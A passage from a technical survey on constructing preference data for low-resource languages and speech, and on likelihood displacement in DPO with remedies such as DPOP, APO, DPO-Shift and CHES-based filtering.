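Model judges work well in high-resource languages. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, compared about 100 pairs of answers each. The judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

Far fewer people have checked model judges in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mention model judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, often with a single judge and too much trust in its verdicts.

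The available checks of LLM judges across languages are discouraging. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same content in different languages and measured how often their verdicts matched. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its best kappa was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports 0.20 to 0.55 for its base judge on six datasets. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly scored a language tutor's answers higher than GPT-5.2 did, and the gaps were larger for Yoruba and Zulu. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating the judge and its prompt separately for each language.

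Another error, inflated scores in low-resource languages, does less damage to preference pairs. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used eight judges and reward models to score the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web received higher scores, and the rank correlation between amount of text and score was −0.81 for the reward models. At the same cut-off, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Yet the judges and reward models generally picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time.

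If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer, the difference between two Hindi answers stays the same. But the bias affects the result when a developer compares a Hindi answer with an English one, or applies a fixed threshold such as the minimum blind score in CAPS. The high accuracy is also weak evidence that judges notice clumsy Hindi, because professionals translated both answers in every pair.

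### Translating English pairs

The cheapest way to get pairs is to translate an English dataset and keep its labels. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Chat translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. They trained three models on the translations and the English originals. GPT-5 Chat then compared each model's answers with those of a version that had received only ordinary fine-tuning, so a win rate below 50% means preference training made the model worse.

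| Model | Korean, DPO (%) | Swahili, DPO (%) | Swahili, CRPO (%) | Bengali, DPO (%) | Bengali, CRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.40 | 38.07 | 43.72 | 35.68 | 36.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.96 | 46.95 | 62.17 | 36.89 | 55.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.85 | 27.33 | 51.98 | 24.59 | 48.57 |

DPO improved every model in Korean, Chinese and Indonesian but made every model worse in Swahili and Bengali. Lee and colleagues attribute the declines to unstable training in languages in which the models have little proficiency.

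Their alternative, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), uses four answers to each Swahili prompt. It ranks the good Swahili answer first, then the good English one, the bad Swahili one and the bad English one. The ranking loss is

$$\sum_{y_i \succ y_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta g(y_i) - \beta g(y_j)\big)\big]$$

where $g$ is the gain in log-probability, as before, and $\Delta_{ij}$ weights each pair by the two answers' places in the ranking. Each term is the DPO loss for two of the answers. The Swahili and English versions have the same content, so four of the six possible pairs differ in one attribute: two in language and two in quality. The language label is a constructed label, because a Swahili question calls for a Swahili answer.

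CRPO did better than DPO throughout the table, but three of its six results in Swahili and Bengali were below 50%. Its full loss also includes ordinary training on the good Swahili answer, which may explain some of the improvement. CLO, an earlier method that contrasts only the target language with English, never reached 50% in either language.

These win rates depend on GPT-5 Chat's command of Swahili. On tests with known answers, the advantage almost disappears. After CRPO, Llama 3 correctly answered 49.2% of Swahili reading questions and 37.0% of general knowledge questions, compared with 47.6% and 36.0% after DPO.

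Translation can also weaken the attribute that a pair is meant to isolate. Google Translate softened the harmful language in the Hausa dataset, which made rejected answers less harmful than the originals. For 3,000 of the 10,000 examples, human editors restored the meaning, corrected the grammar, adjusted the formality and replaced Western organisations with plausible local ones. In these pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies with a harmful request. The 7,000 unedited pairs contrast two safe answers of different quality.

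Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on the edited refusals, then applied DPO, with Google's Gemini as the judge. DPO reduced wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 40.5% to 11.0%, but the quality score for the Hausa in its refusals fell from 0.238 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the model had a wrongful refusal rate of 9.6% and a quality score of 0.021, so DPO may simply have undone the fine-tuning. Adding the 7,000 unedited examples raised the quality score after fine-tuning to 0.350, but DPO still lowered it to 0.036.

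Automatic safety metrics can also mislead. The untrained model refused all 500 harmful requests, but Gemini rated the language of 96% of those refusals as poor, and the model often failed to engage with the Hausa prompt at all.

### Using a translator's corrections

Translators who correct machine output produce preference pairs as a by-product. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) takes such pairs from two existing collections. The English sentence is the prompt, the corrected translation is the chosen output, and the raw machine translation is the rejected one. The differences can be very small. In one German example, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the translator replaced it with "Verräter".

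Sometimes the translator changes nothing, and one of the paper's sample pairs has the same German sentence on both sides. The margin of such a pair is always zero, so DPO learns nothing from it, and developers should remove it.

The training set had 100 pairs for each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Pokharel and colleagues used a modified loss without a reference model:

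$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The second term, with $\alpha = 2$, is intended to reflect how clear the preference is. On held-out pairs, the model trained with this loss ranked the corrected translation higher more often than one trained with DPO, by 16% on average. This comparison does not measure the quality of the model's own translations.

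The added term also works differently from their description. Because log-probabilities are negative, the ratio shrinks as the chosen translation becomes more likely, whereas they expect it to grow. If the chosen translation has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8, compared with 1 if they were equally likely. As printed, the term therefore softens each update, especially for short texts.

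### Using the model's better language

A model may translate from English into Korean better than from German into Korean. *EnAnchored-X2X* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave models the English version of each sentence along with the German one. GPT-4 rated these translations 82.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 78.5 for those made without the English.

Yang and colleagues sampled four translations with English help and paired the best with the worst. They had no reliable metric for translation between two non-English languages, so they trained a scorer to compare each translation with the English version. A developer could instead label every translation made with English help as chosen and every one made without it as rejected, much as RLCD does with its two prompts, but individual scores varied by about 20 points, so many of those labels would probably be wrong.

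Across 72 language directions, Llama 2's score on BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with a reference, rose from 63.4 before any fine-tuning to 68.9. All nine languages in the experiment were large. The method would help less in a language that the model translates poorly even from English.

*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) has models score their own answers in ten languages using an English prompt, because the models follow English instructions best. It then discards the half of the preference pairs whose updates align least with the combined direction of training across languages.

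### Mixing made faults with found ones

Some faults are easy to recognise in any language. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, had two language models, GaMS and EuroLLM, translate English encyclopedia and news articles into Slovene. They turned the translations into about 35,000 preference pairs of four kinds:

| Fault in the rejected translation | Share of pairs | How the pair arises |
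|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 22% | A language identifier finds that only one of the two translations is in Slovene |
| Truncation | 3% | One translation is complete and the other has less than half as many characters as the source |
| Unwanted heading | 20% | A program adds a phrase such as "Slovenski prevod:" (Slovene translation) to the chosen text |
| Lower predicted quality | 55% | The two COMET scores differ by more than 0.05 |

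COMET predicts how people would rate a translation. The minimum score difference of 0.05 is meant to keep small random errors in the metric from determining the preference labels.

Only the heading pairs are pure controlled variation, since the two texts are otherwise identical. In the wrong-language pairs, EuroLLM probably wrote most of the chosen translations and GaMS most of the rejected ones, because in a later test GaMS used the wrong language in 9.5% of articles and EuroLLM in 1%. DPO could therefore also have learned incidental differences between the two models' styles.

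Training GaMS on the pairs reduced wrong-language and truncation errors from 13% of articles to 0.8%. The model's average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, but more than half of the pairs were also labelled with COMET. The improvement was small on a public benchmark that compares translations with references. BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, rose from 0.277 to 0.281. Producing the pairs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and training took 112, so a small group could do both.

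### An agreement error in Swahili

A program can use grammar rules to make more specific faults. Swahili nouns belong to classes, and many adjectives take a prefix that matches the noun's class. Adjectives describing *kitabu* (book) take *ki-*, so "a good book" is *kitabu kizuri*. *Mzuri* goes with nouns such as *mtu* (person), as in *mtu mzuri* ("a good person"), so *kitabu mzuri* has the wrong agreement.

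To build a pair, a developer can take a sentence by a native writer, such as *Nimesoma kitabu kizuri* ("I have read a good book"), and replace *kizuri* with *mzuri*. The original is the chosen output and the altered sentence is the rejected one. The two differ only in that word, and the label follows from the grammar.

A dataset of only such pairs would be confounded. If *kizuri* is always in the chosen sentence and *mzuri* in the rejected one, the policy can fit every label by preferring *kizuri* after any noun. The developer should add pairs in which *mtu mzuri* is chosen over *mtu kizuri*, so that the right prefix depends on the noun.

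The program also has to handle exceptions. *Kijana* (young person) begins with *ki-* but refers to a person, so *kijana mzuri* is correct, and a rule based only on the start of the noun would mark it as wrong. Some adjectives, such as *safi* (clean), take no prefix at all.

A model that sometimes gets agreement wrong can learn it from these pairs, but it can't learn idiom, register or cultural fit from them, because both sentences in a pair have these in common. A word-for-word translation of "it's raining cats and dogs" can have perfect agreement and still make no sense to a Swahili reader. *Shikamoo* is a respectful greeting for an elder and *mambo* a casual one between friends. Both are correct Swahili, so agreement rules can't determine which is appropriate. Advice that assumes everyone has a credit card may be useless to many readers even if its grammar is correct. Someone who knows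 the language and its speakers has to supply these distinctions.

Even the agreement pair involves a choice of register. In Nairobi, for example, people often simplify agreement in conversation, so the pair favours standard Swahili over an everyday variety.

### Keeping a model fluent

Some constructed pairs go beyond grammar. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a fluency scorer for Norwegian on pairs that contrast sentences from language learners' essays with corrected versions. They also used pairs that contrast native sentences with versions machine-translated into English and back, which often have the stilted wording typical of translations. When native speakers agreed on which of two texts was more fluent, the scorer picked the same one 85.5% of the time.

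Their main experiment shows that the judge doesn't have to be fluent. They started with a language model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text and used 1,000 English examples to teach it to answer requests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and a judge, Mistral Nemo, scored them, guided by an English reference answer. The model learned only from its own answers, so it never had to imitate Mistral Nemo's poor Norwegian.

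Five native speakers compared the fluency of 300 pairs of answers, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. The trained model had a win rate of 67.5% against a model trained on translated answers and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo itself. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2. The resulting models all scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and their scores barely correlated with the judges' fluency (0.067).

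Using even 1,000 machine-translated Norwegian examples at the start of training, instead of English ones, reduced the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0. This is a reason to draw both outputs in a preference pair from the model being trained, or at least to avoid translated text as the chosen output.

The approach needs a model that already writes the language well and a judge that understands it. All eight judges answered at least 86% of Norwegian reading questions correctly. A judge that understood Hausa poorly could not reliably identify the better answer, and the model might not write Hausa fluently, which would leave no fluency to preserve.

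### Speech

A language may have a speech recogniser but no good synthesiser. *ALIGN2SPEAK* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2025) uses such a recogniser to train a synthesiser by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that needs no preference pairs. The synthesiser makes 12 recordings of each script, and a program scores them on character error rate, similarity to the target voice and predicted sound quality. Training then makes the recordings that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

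The synthesiser already supported six European languages. With 30 minutes of Portuguese recordings, its character error rate in Portuguese fell from 33.00% to 3.94%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone brought a large improvement, and GRPO lowered the error further. Hussain and colleagues show the intermediate result in a chart without stating the number, so GRPO's exact share of the 29-point drop is unclear.

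An experiment on English isolates the effect of preference training. DPO lowered the character error rate from 2.68% to 0.89% and GRPO lowered it to 0.56%, both starting from the same model. With guidance, a setting that makes the output follow the script and the target voice more closely, all three models had almost the same error rate: 0.57% for the starting model, 0.55% for DPO and 0.53% for GRPO.

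The speech recogniser Whisper both supplied the reward and measured the errors, which favours the trained model. It also handles Portuguese well, so the experiment simulates a shortage of recordings but not the weak recogniser that a developer would have in many smaller languages.

Data can also be scarce when speakers mix two large languages. Yeo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech*, trained a synthesiser on conversations that mixed Mandarin and English, then used its speech to train a recogniser. They ranked several recordings of each script by transcription errors, predicted quality and language mix, and paired the best with the worst for DPO. INTP also includes mixed-language scripts, but ranks its recordings by word error rate alone.

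The language mix of a recording is the share of its duration that is not in its main language:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{T - \max_k T_k}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total duration and $T_k$ is the time in language $k$. A recording with 7 seconds of Mandarin and 3 of English has a mix of 0.3. The closer this is to the mix in a real recording of the same script, the better the score. The measure doesn't check which words are in which language, so it works only alongside the error rate.

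The table shows the recogniser's error rates on two sets of real conversations.

| Training data for the recogniser | DevMAN (%) | DevSGE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of real speech | 12.1 | 17.8 |
| With 100 hours of synthetic speech, no DPO | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| With synthetic speech after DPO on errors and quality | 9.6 | 15.1 |
| With synthetic speech after DPO on errors, quality and mix | 8.9 | 14.2 |

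On DevMAN, synthetic speech without DPO accounts for 2.0 of the 3.2 points of improvement. DPO adds 1.2, of which 0.7 comes from the language mix. These results are better evidence than the synthesiser's own scores, because the test uses real speech. But the recogniser that ranked the recordings was trained on transcribed conversations of the same kind, and many communities don't have such transcripts.

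For *LATINX*, Chary and Arjona Ramírez (2025) trained a speech synthesiser for six languages on more than 9,700 hours of speech, only 18 of them in Romanian. They made five recordings of each script and accepted a pair only if one recording had both a lower word error rate and a closer match to the target voice than the other. They also discarded any recording with more than 20% word errors. Romanian recordings averaged 28.85% word errors before DPO, so this limit probably removed a large share of them.

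DPO lowered the Romanian error rate to 14.68%. Listeners rated the voices as more similar to the target (3.87 out of 5, up from 3.60) but less natural (3.31, down from 3.61). Of the 306 listeners, 212 were native speakers of English and 67 of Portuguese, so few can have been native speakers of Romanian. Before DPO, the synthetic Romanian scored higher for naturalness than real recordings (3.61 against 3.46). Chary and Arjona Ramírez suspect that this was due to the lack of native listeners and the poor quality of some real recordings.

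## When nearly identical pairs make training go wrong

In the Swahili agreement pair, *kitabu kizuri* and *kitabu mzuri* differ in one word, so the reason for the label is clear. But training on pairs this similar can make the chosen output less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two outputs, so it falls whenever the rejected output loses more probability than the chosen one, even if both lose probability.

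Suppose the correct "bass" recording in the worked pair loses 2 nats and the wrong one loses 7, so the margin is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, just as it did when the correct recording gained 2 nats. But the correct recording is now only $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely as before, a drop called likelihood displacement.

Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, other outputs must gain what these two lose. Suppose the synthesiser at first reads "bass" correctly 30% of the time, reads it as the fish 60% of the time, and skips or garbles the word the other 10%. If the log-probabilities of the first two fall by 2 and 7 nats, their probabilities drop to 4.1% and 0.05%, and the synthesiser skips or garbles the word 95.9% of the time. The loss and the margin would still improve, so a developer who watches only those would think the run had succeeded.

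### How shared tokens pull the chosen output down

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reports that chosen outputs lost probability when they differed from the rejected ones by only a few edits. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) adopts the same assumptions and works out how one DPO update affects each token.

A pair might consist of the solution "12 × 15 = 180, so six boxes hold 30 each" and a damaged copy with 170 in place of 180. The tokens before the changed number keep their probabilities. At the number, the update raises the probability of 180 and lowers that of 170, as intended. The shared tokens that follow cause the trouble. The update pushes the probability of "30" up after 180 and down after 170, but the two contexts are so similar that both pushes act on nearly the same parameters.

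The strength of each push is 1 minus the token's current probability, and the stronger push determines whether the token becomes more or less likely. Suppose "30" has a probability of 0.9 after 180 and 0.7 after 170, where it no longer makes sense. The upward push is then 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3, so "30" becomes less likely in the correct solution too.

In a simplified case, each position has two possible tokens and the model starts undecided between 180 and 170. The changed number gains 1 unit of log-probability, and each later token with these probabilities loses 0.04. With more than 25 such tokens, the total loss would exceed the gain.

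Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. The chosen answer gave the right sentiment and the rejected answer gave the opposite. The probability of the chosen answer rose when the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative." That probability fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Cutting both answers soon after the changed word should therefore reduce the problem, as long as the model doesn't learn to stop there.

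The same analysis gives a general condition. Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability and $b$ that of the rejected output's. After a small DPO update, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. If $\|a\|^2 = 4$, $\|b\|^2 = 9$ and $a \cdot b = 5$, the chosen output loses $1C$ and the rejected one loses $4C$. The margin still grows by $3C$. With a small or negative overlap $a \cdot b$, the chosen output would rise and the rejected one would fall. Both can also rise together, if the chosen output has the larger gradient.

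### When "No" turns into "Yes"

The chosen answer's probability can also fall when the two answers share no tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, so no later tokens could interfere. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

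| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The fall in the last row is large but harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. IPO produced similar results, since it also depends only on the margin.

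Razin and colleagues explain this using the model's internal vectors. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector called a hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector, called an unembedding. The more closely a token's unembedding aligns with the hidden embedding, the more probable the token is. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so any other token whose unembedding points in that direction also becomes more probable.

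A one-dimensional version shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. If Yes is at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2, then No minus Never is +1, so the preference moves the hidden embedding towards Yes. If the probabilities start at 80% for No and 10% each for Never and Yes, one unit of movement changes them to 51% for No, 2% for Never and 47% for Yes. Real models have thousands of dimensions and also adjust the tokens' vectors, but subtracting one negative answer's vector from the other can still cancel what they share and leave a difference that points in another direction.

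Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, proved that the probability of the chosen answer always rises when the answers are single tokens. Their proof assumes that the hidden embeddings stay fixed and only the last layer is trained, which rules out the movement that Razin and colleagues describe. Real training changes both, so a pair of outputs that differ only in the final token isn't necessarily safe.

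### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues found that displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Their theorem says, roughly, that the chosen output falls faster when its embeddings align with those of the rejected output, and more slowly when they align with each other. From this they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

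$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected outputs. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The score also tends to be high when the rejected output is longer, so there is a second version that uses averages instead of sums.

To test the CHES score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 at five levels of similarity, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The chosen answers always lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and they gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the warning sign, did not predict these drops in probability. The chosen answers became more likely on average at almost every level of edit distance.

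Both accounts trace the problem to pairs of outputs that the model processes similarly, but they differ on whether overlap in wording reveals such pairs. Their different data probably explain much of this disagreement. The answers in UltraFeedback vary in length, topic and style as well as overlap, while Yuan and colleagues varied little except the shared ending. Edit distance may therefore be a poor warning sign for ordinary pairs, but a long shared ending can still harm training on constructed ones.

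### Training on refusals made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge identified the refusals, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. The results on unseen requests were similar. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a deliberate trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

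This is a reason for caution about the cancellation argument for controlled variation. When both answers refuse, refusal is a shared attribute, so its weight would stay the same in the linear model. In these networks, training to separate two similar refusals moved probability to answers that complied. Refusals dropped both when every training pair contained two refusals and when every pair contained two compliant answers.

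Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer generally had lower CHES scores. DPO on a separate dataset, with answers from various models and human labels, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. These results favour pairs in which only one answer shows the desired behaviour over pairs in which both do.

### Spillover between related responses

An update on one pair can also change how likely the responses in another pair are. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied one DPO update to a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they applied one update to a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became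 less likely.

Kim and colleagues attribute the falls to related responses affecting each other. Their single pair gave better results than those of Razin and colleagues, perhaps because they examined one update rather than the largest fall in a full run.

Constructed datasets may be especially prone to spillover because the same recipe produces every pair. In the Swahili dataset, for example, training on a pair where *kitabu mzuri* is the rejected phrase may at first also lower the probability of *mtu mzuri*, which is the chosen phrase in another pair. Developers can check for spillover by tracking the probability of the chosen outputs separately for each kind of pair.

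### Rewarding the chosen output directly

The simplest remedy adds ordinary training on the chosen output. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) writes the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusals further.

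A drawback of the combined loss is that the model learns to copy the chosen output, including faults that both recordings share, such as a metallic voice. Its two terms can also push the parameters in conflicting directions, according to *LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong answers for mathematics tests. *LookAlike* instead alternates between the terms by batch or by epoch, and reports more consistent results than with the combined loss.

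DPO-Positive (DPOP), the remedy of Pal and colleagues, acts only when the chosen output has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda \max(0,\, -g(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $g(y_w)$ is the chosen output's gain and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the margin is 5 and the gain is −2. With $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 10, which brings the total to −5 and the loss to 0.974. That is higher than the initial 0.693, so this outcome no longer lowers the loss. When the gain is positive, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as in DPO.

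Yuan and colleagues compared these losses on human-labelled summaries of Reddit posts. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries. DPOP and other methods that explicitly reward the chosen output made the chosen summaries steadily more likely. The strength of the penalty is an extra setting to tune, because a weak penalty allows some displacement and a strong one makes the loss mostly about preserving the chosen output. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) avoids the extra setting by measuring the policy's distance from the reference model differently.

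### Setting a direction for each output

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed along with CLAIR, gives each output its own direction. One version pushes the chosen output up and the rejected one down, and another pushes both down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta g(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta g(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(\beta g(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta g(y_w) - \beta g(y_l)\big)$$

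In APO-zero, the push on each output weakens as that output's log-probability moves away from its starting value. Suppose the chosen output has lost 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the upward push on the chosen output has a weight of 0.248, while the downward push on the rejected one has a weight of only 0.007. Under DPO, both pushes would have a weight of 0.008, so training would do little to restore the chosen output's probability.

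But APO-zero doesn't guarantee that the chosen output becomes more likely, because raising its probability and lowering the rejected output's probability both change the same parameters. The loss starts at 0 and falls to −0.118 if the chosen output loses 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses 7. That is almost as low as the −0.124 it reaches if the chosen output gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 3.

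The right version depends on whether the chosen outputs are better than what the model already writes. The table shows Llama 3 8B's best gain, in percentage points, on the June version of MixEval-Hard.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Two answers by Llama, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Two answers by other models, judged | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
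| Llama's answer and a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were usually better than Llama's own answers, so raising their probability helped and lowering it did harm. In the third row, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama, and APO-down worked best. Choosing the wrong version can therefore give a worse result than staying with DPO. In the last row, no version helped, but ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised the score by 2.45 points.

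*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a paper on teaching language models new words, reports a similar benefit. In its early experiments, DPO made both the chosen and rejected outputs less likely, and the generated text degenerated. Training was much more stable with a related loss that adds a reward for making the chosen output more likely.

### Weakening the push on the rejected output

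Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected output's gain by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta g(y_w) - f \beta g(y_l)\big)$$

In the earlier example, with squared gradients of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, DPO lowers the chosen output by $C$. With $f = 0.75$, the chosen output changes by $(4 - 0.75 \times 5)C = +0.25C$ and the rejected one by $(5 - 0.75 \times 9)C = -1.75C$. The chosen output now rises, but the margin grows by $2C$ instead of $3C$.

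Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs whenever the overlap between the two gradients is large enough to matter but smaller than the rejected output's squared gradient. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gradients overlapped positively on 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the method would slow margin growth on 81.7% of pairs. They recommend an $f$ close to 1, which raises the chosen probability with only a slight loss of margin. They tried both a fixed $f$ and one that changes steadily during training, and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

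No single value of $f$ suits every pair. In the example, any value above 0.8 would still let the probability of the chosen output fall. If the two outputs overlapped more, $f$ would have to be lower, and if they didn't overlap at all, DPO would need no correction.

### Images, video and speech

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human-labelled pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The margin grew, but the denoising errors rose on both the chosen and the rejected pictures. During longer training, generated pictures developed oversaturated colours and unnatural textures. The training data were ordinary pairs of different pictures, so displacement doesn't require nearly identical outputs.

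Their remedy recalculates the multiplier at every update:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\, \frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

Here $g^w$ and $g^l$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's noise estimates, and $\mu$ is a safety allowance between 0 and 1. The multiplier stays between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the gradients don't conflict. In the numerical example, $\mu = 0$ would give a multiplier of 4/5 = 0.8, the value at which the chosen output stops falling. The guarantee holds only for small steps, and is approximate because the calculation uses the network's output instead of all its parameters.

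The table shows PickScore, multiplied by 100, and ImageReward, a similar metric.

| Training | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SDXL PickScore | SDXL ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.047 | 22.90 | 0.905 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.68 | 0.662 | 22.28 | 0.853 |
| DPO | 21.31 | 0.171 | 22.88 | 1.016 |
| DPOP | 21.44 | 0.374 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO with the adaptive multiplier | 21.74 | 0.621 | 23.08 | 1.033 |

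The multiplier improved on DPO for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and added about half a percent to training time. But ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the multiplier on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The multiplier had a clearer advantage on SDXL, where fine-tuning made the pictures worse, perhaps because the chosen pictures were no better than what SDXL already produced.

*Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same weakness in video generators, where the margin can grow while both errors increase, and adds ordinary training on the chosen videos. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies Diffusion-DPO to trajectories, limits how much a larger error on the rejected sample can lower the loss. This limit resembles the finite target in ASAP, but applies to the rejected sample's error instead of the margin.

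The evidence for speech is less direct. *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DPO was unstable on one of its tasks and needed early stopping to protect speech quality, but does not identify the cause. DPO alone was also unstable in the study of laughs and coughs and in the study of emphasis. In the emphasis study, Chen and colleagues eventually gave ordinary training ten times the weight of the DPO loss. Displacement could explain all three cases, but so could a high learning rate or too many passes through the data. Recording the denoising error or log-probability of the chosen clips would help distinguish these causes.

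### Filtering out the riskiest pairs

Filtering by CHES leaves the loss function unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusals then became more common instead of rarer. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that, refusals fell again.

Scoring takes little compute because the model processes each pair only once, without any training. The main drawback is the lost data, since keeping 5% of 10,000 pairs leaves 500.

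Filtering also fits poorly with controlled variation, because a strict filter would tend to remove the most carefully matched pairs. If two outputs are almost identical, their average embeddings nearly coincide and the length-adjusted score is close to zero, which is near the top of the range when the averages have similar magnitudes. For constructed data, it seems better to use the score to choose between several versions of an edit, or to decide which pairs need a protective loss. Razin and colleagues tested the filter only on refusals, so its value for pronunciation or grammar is unknown.

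### When a falling probability is harmless

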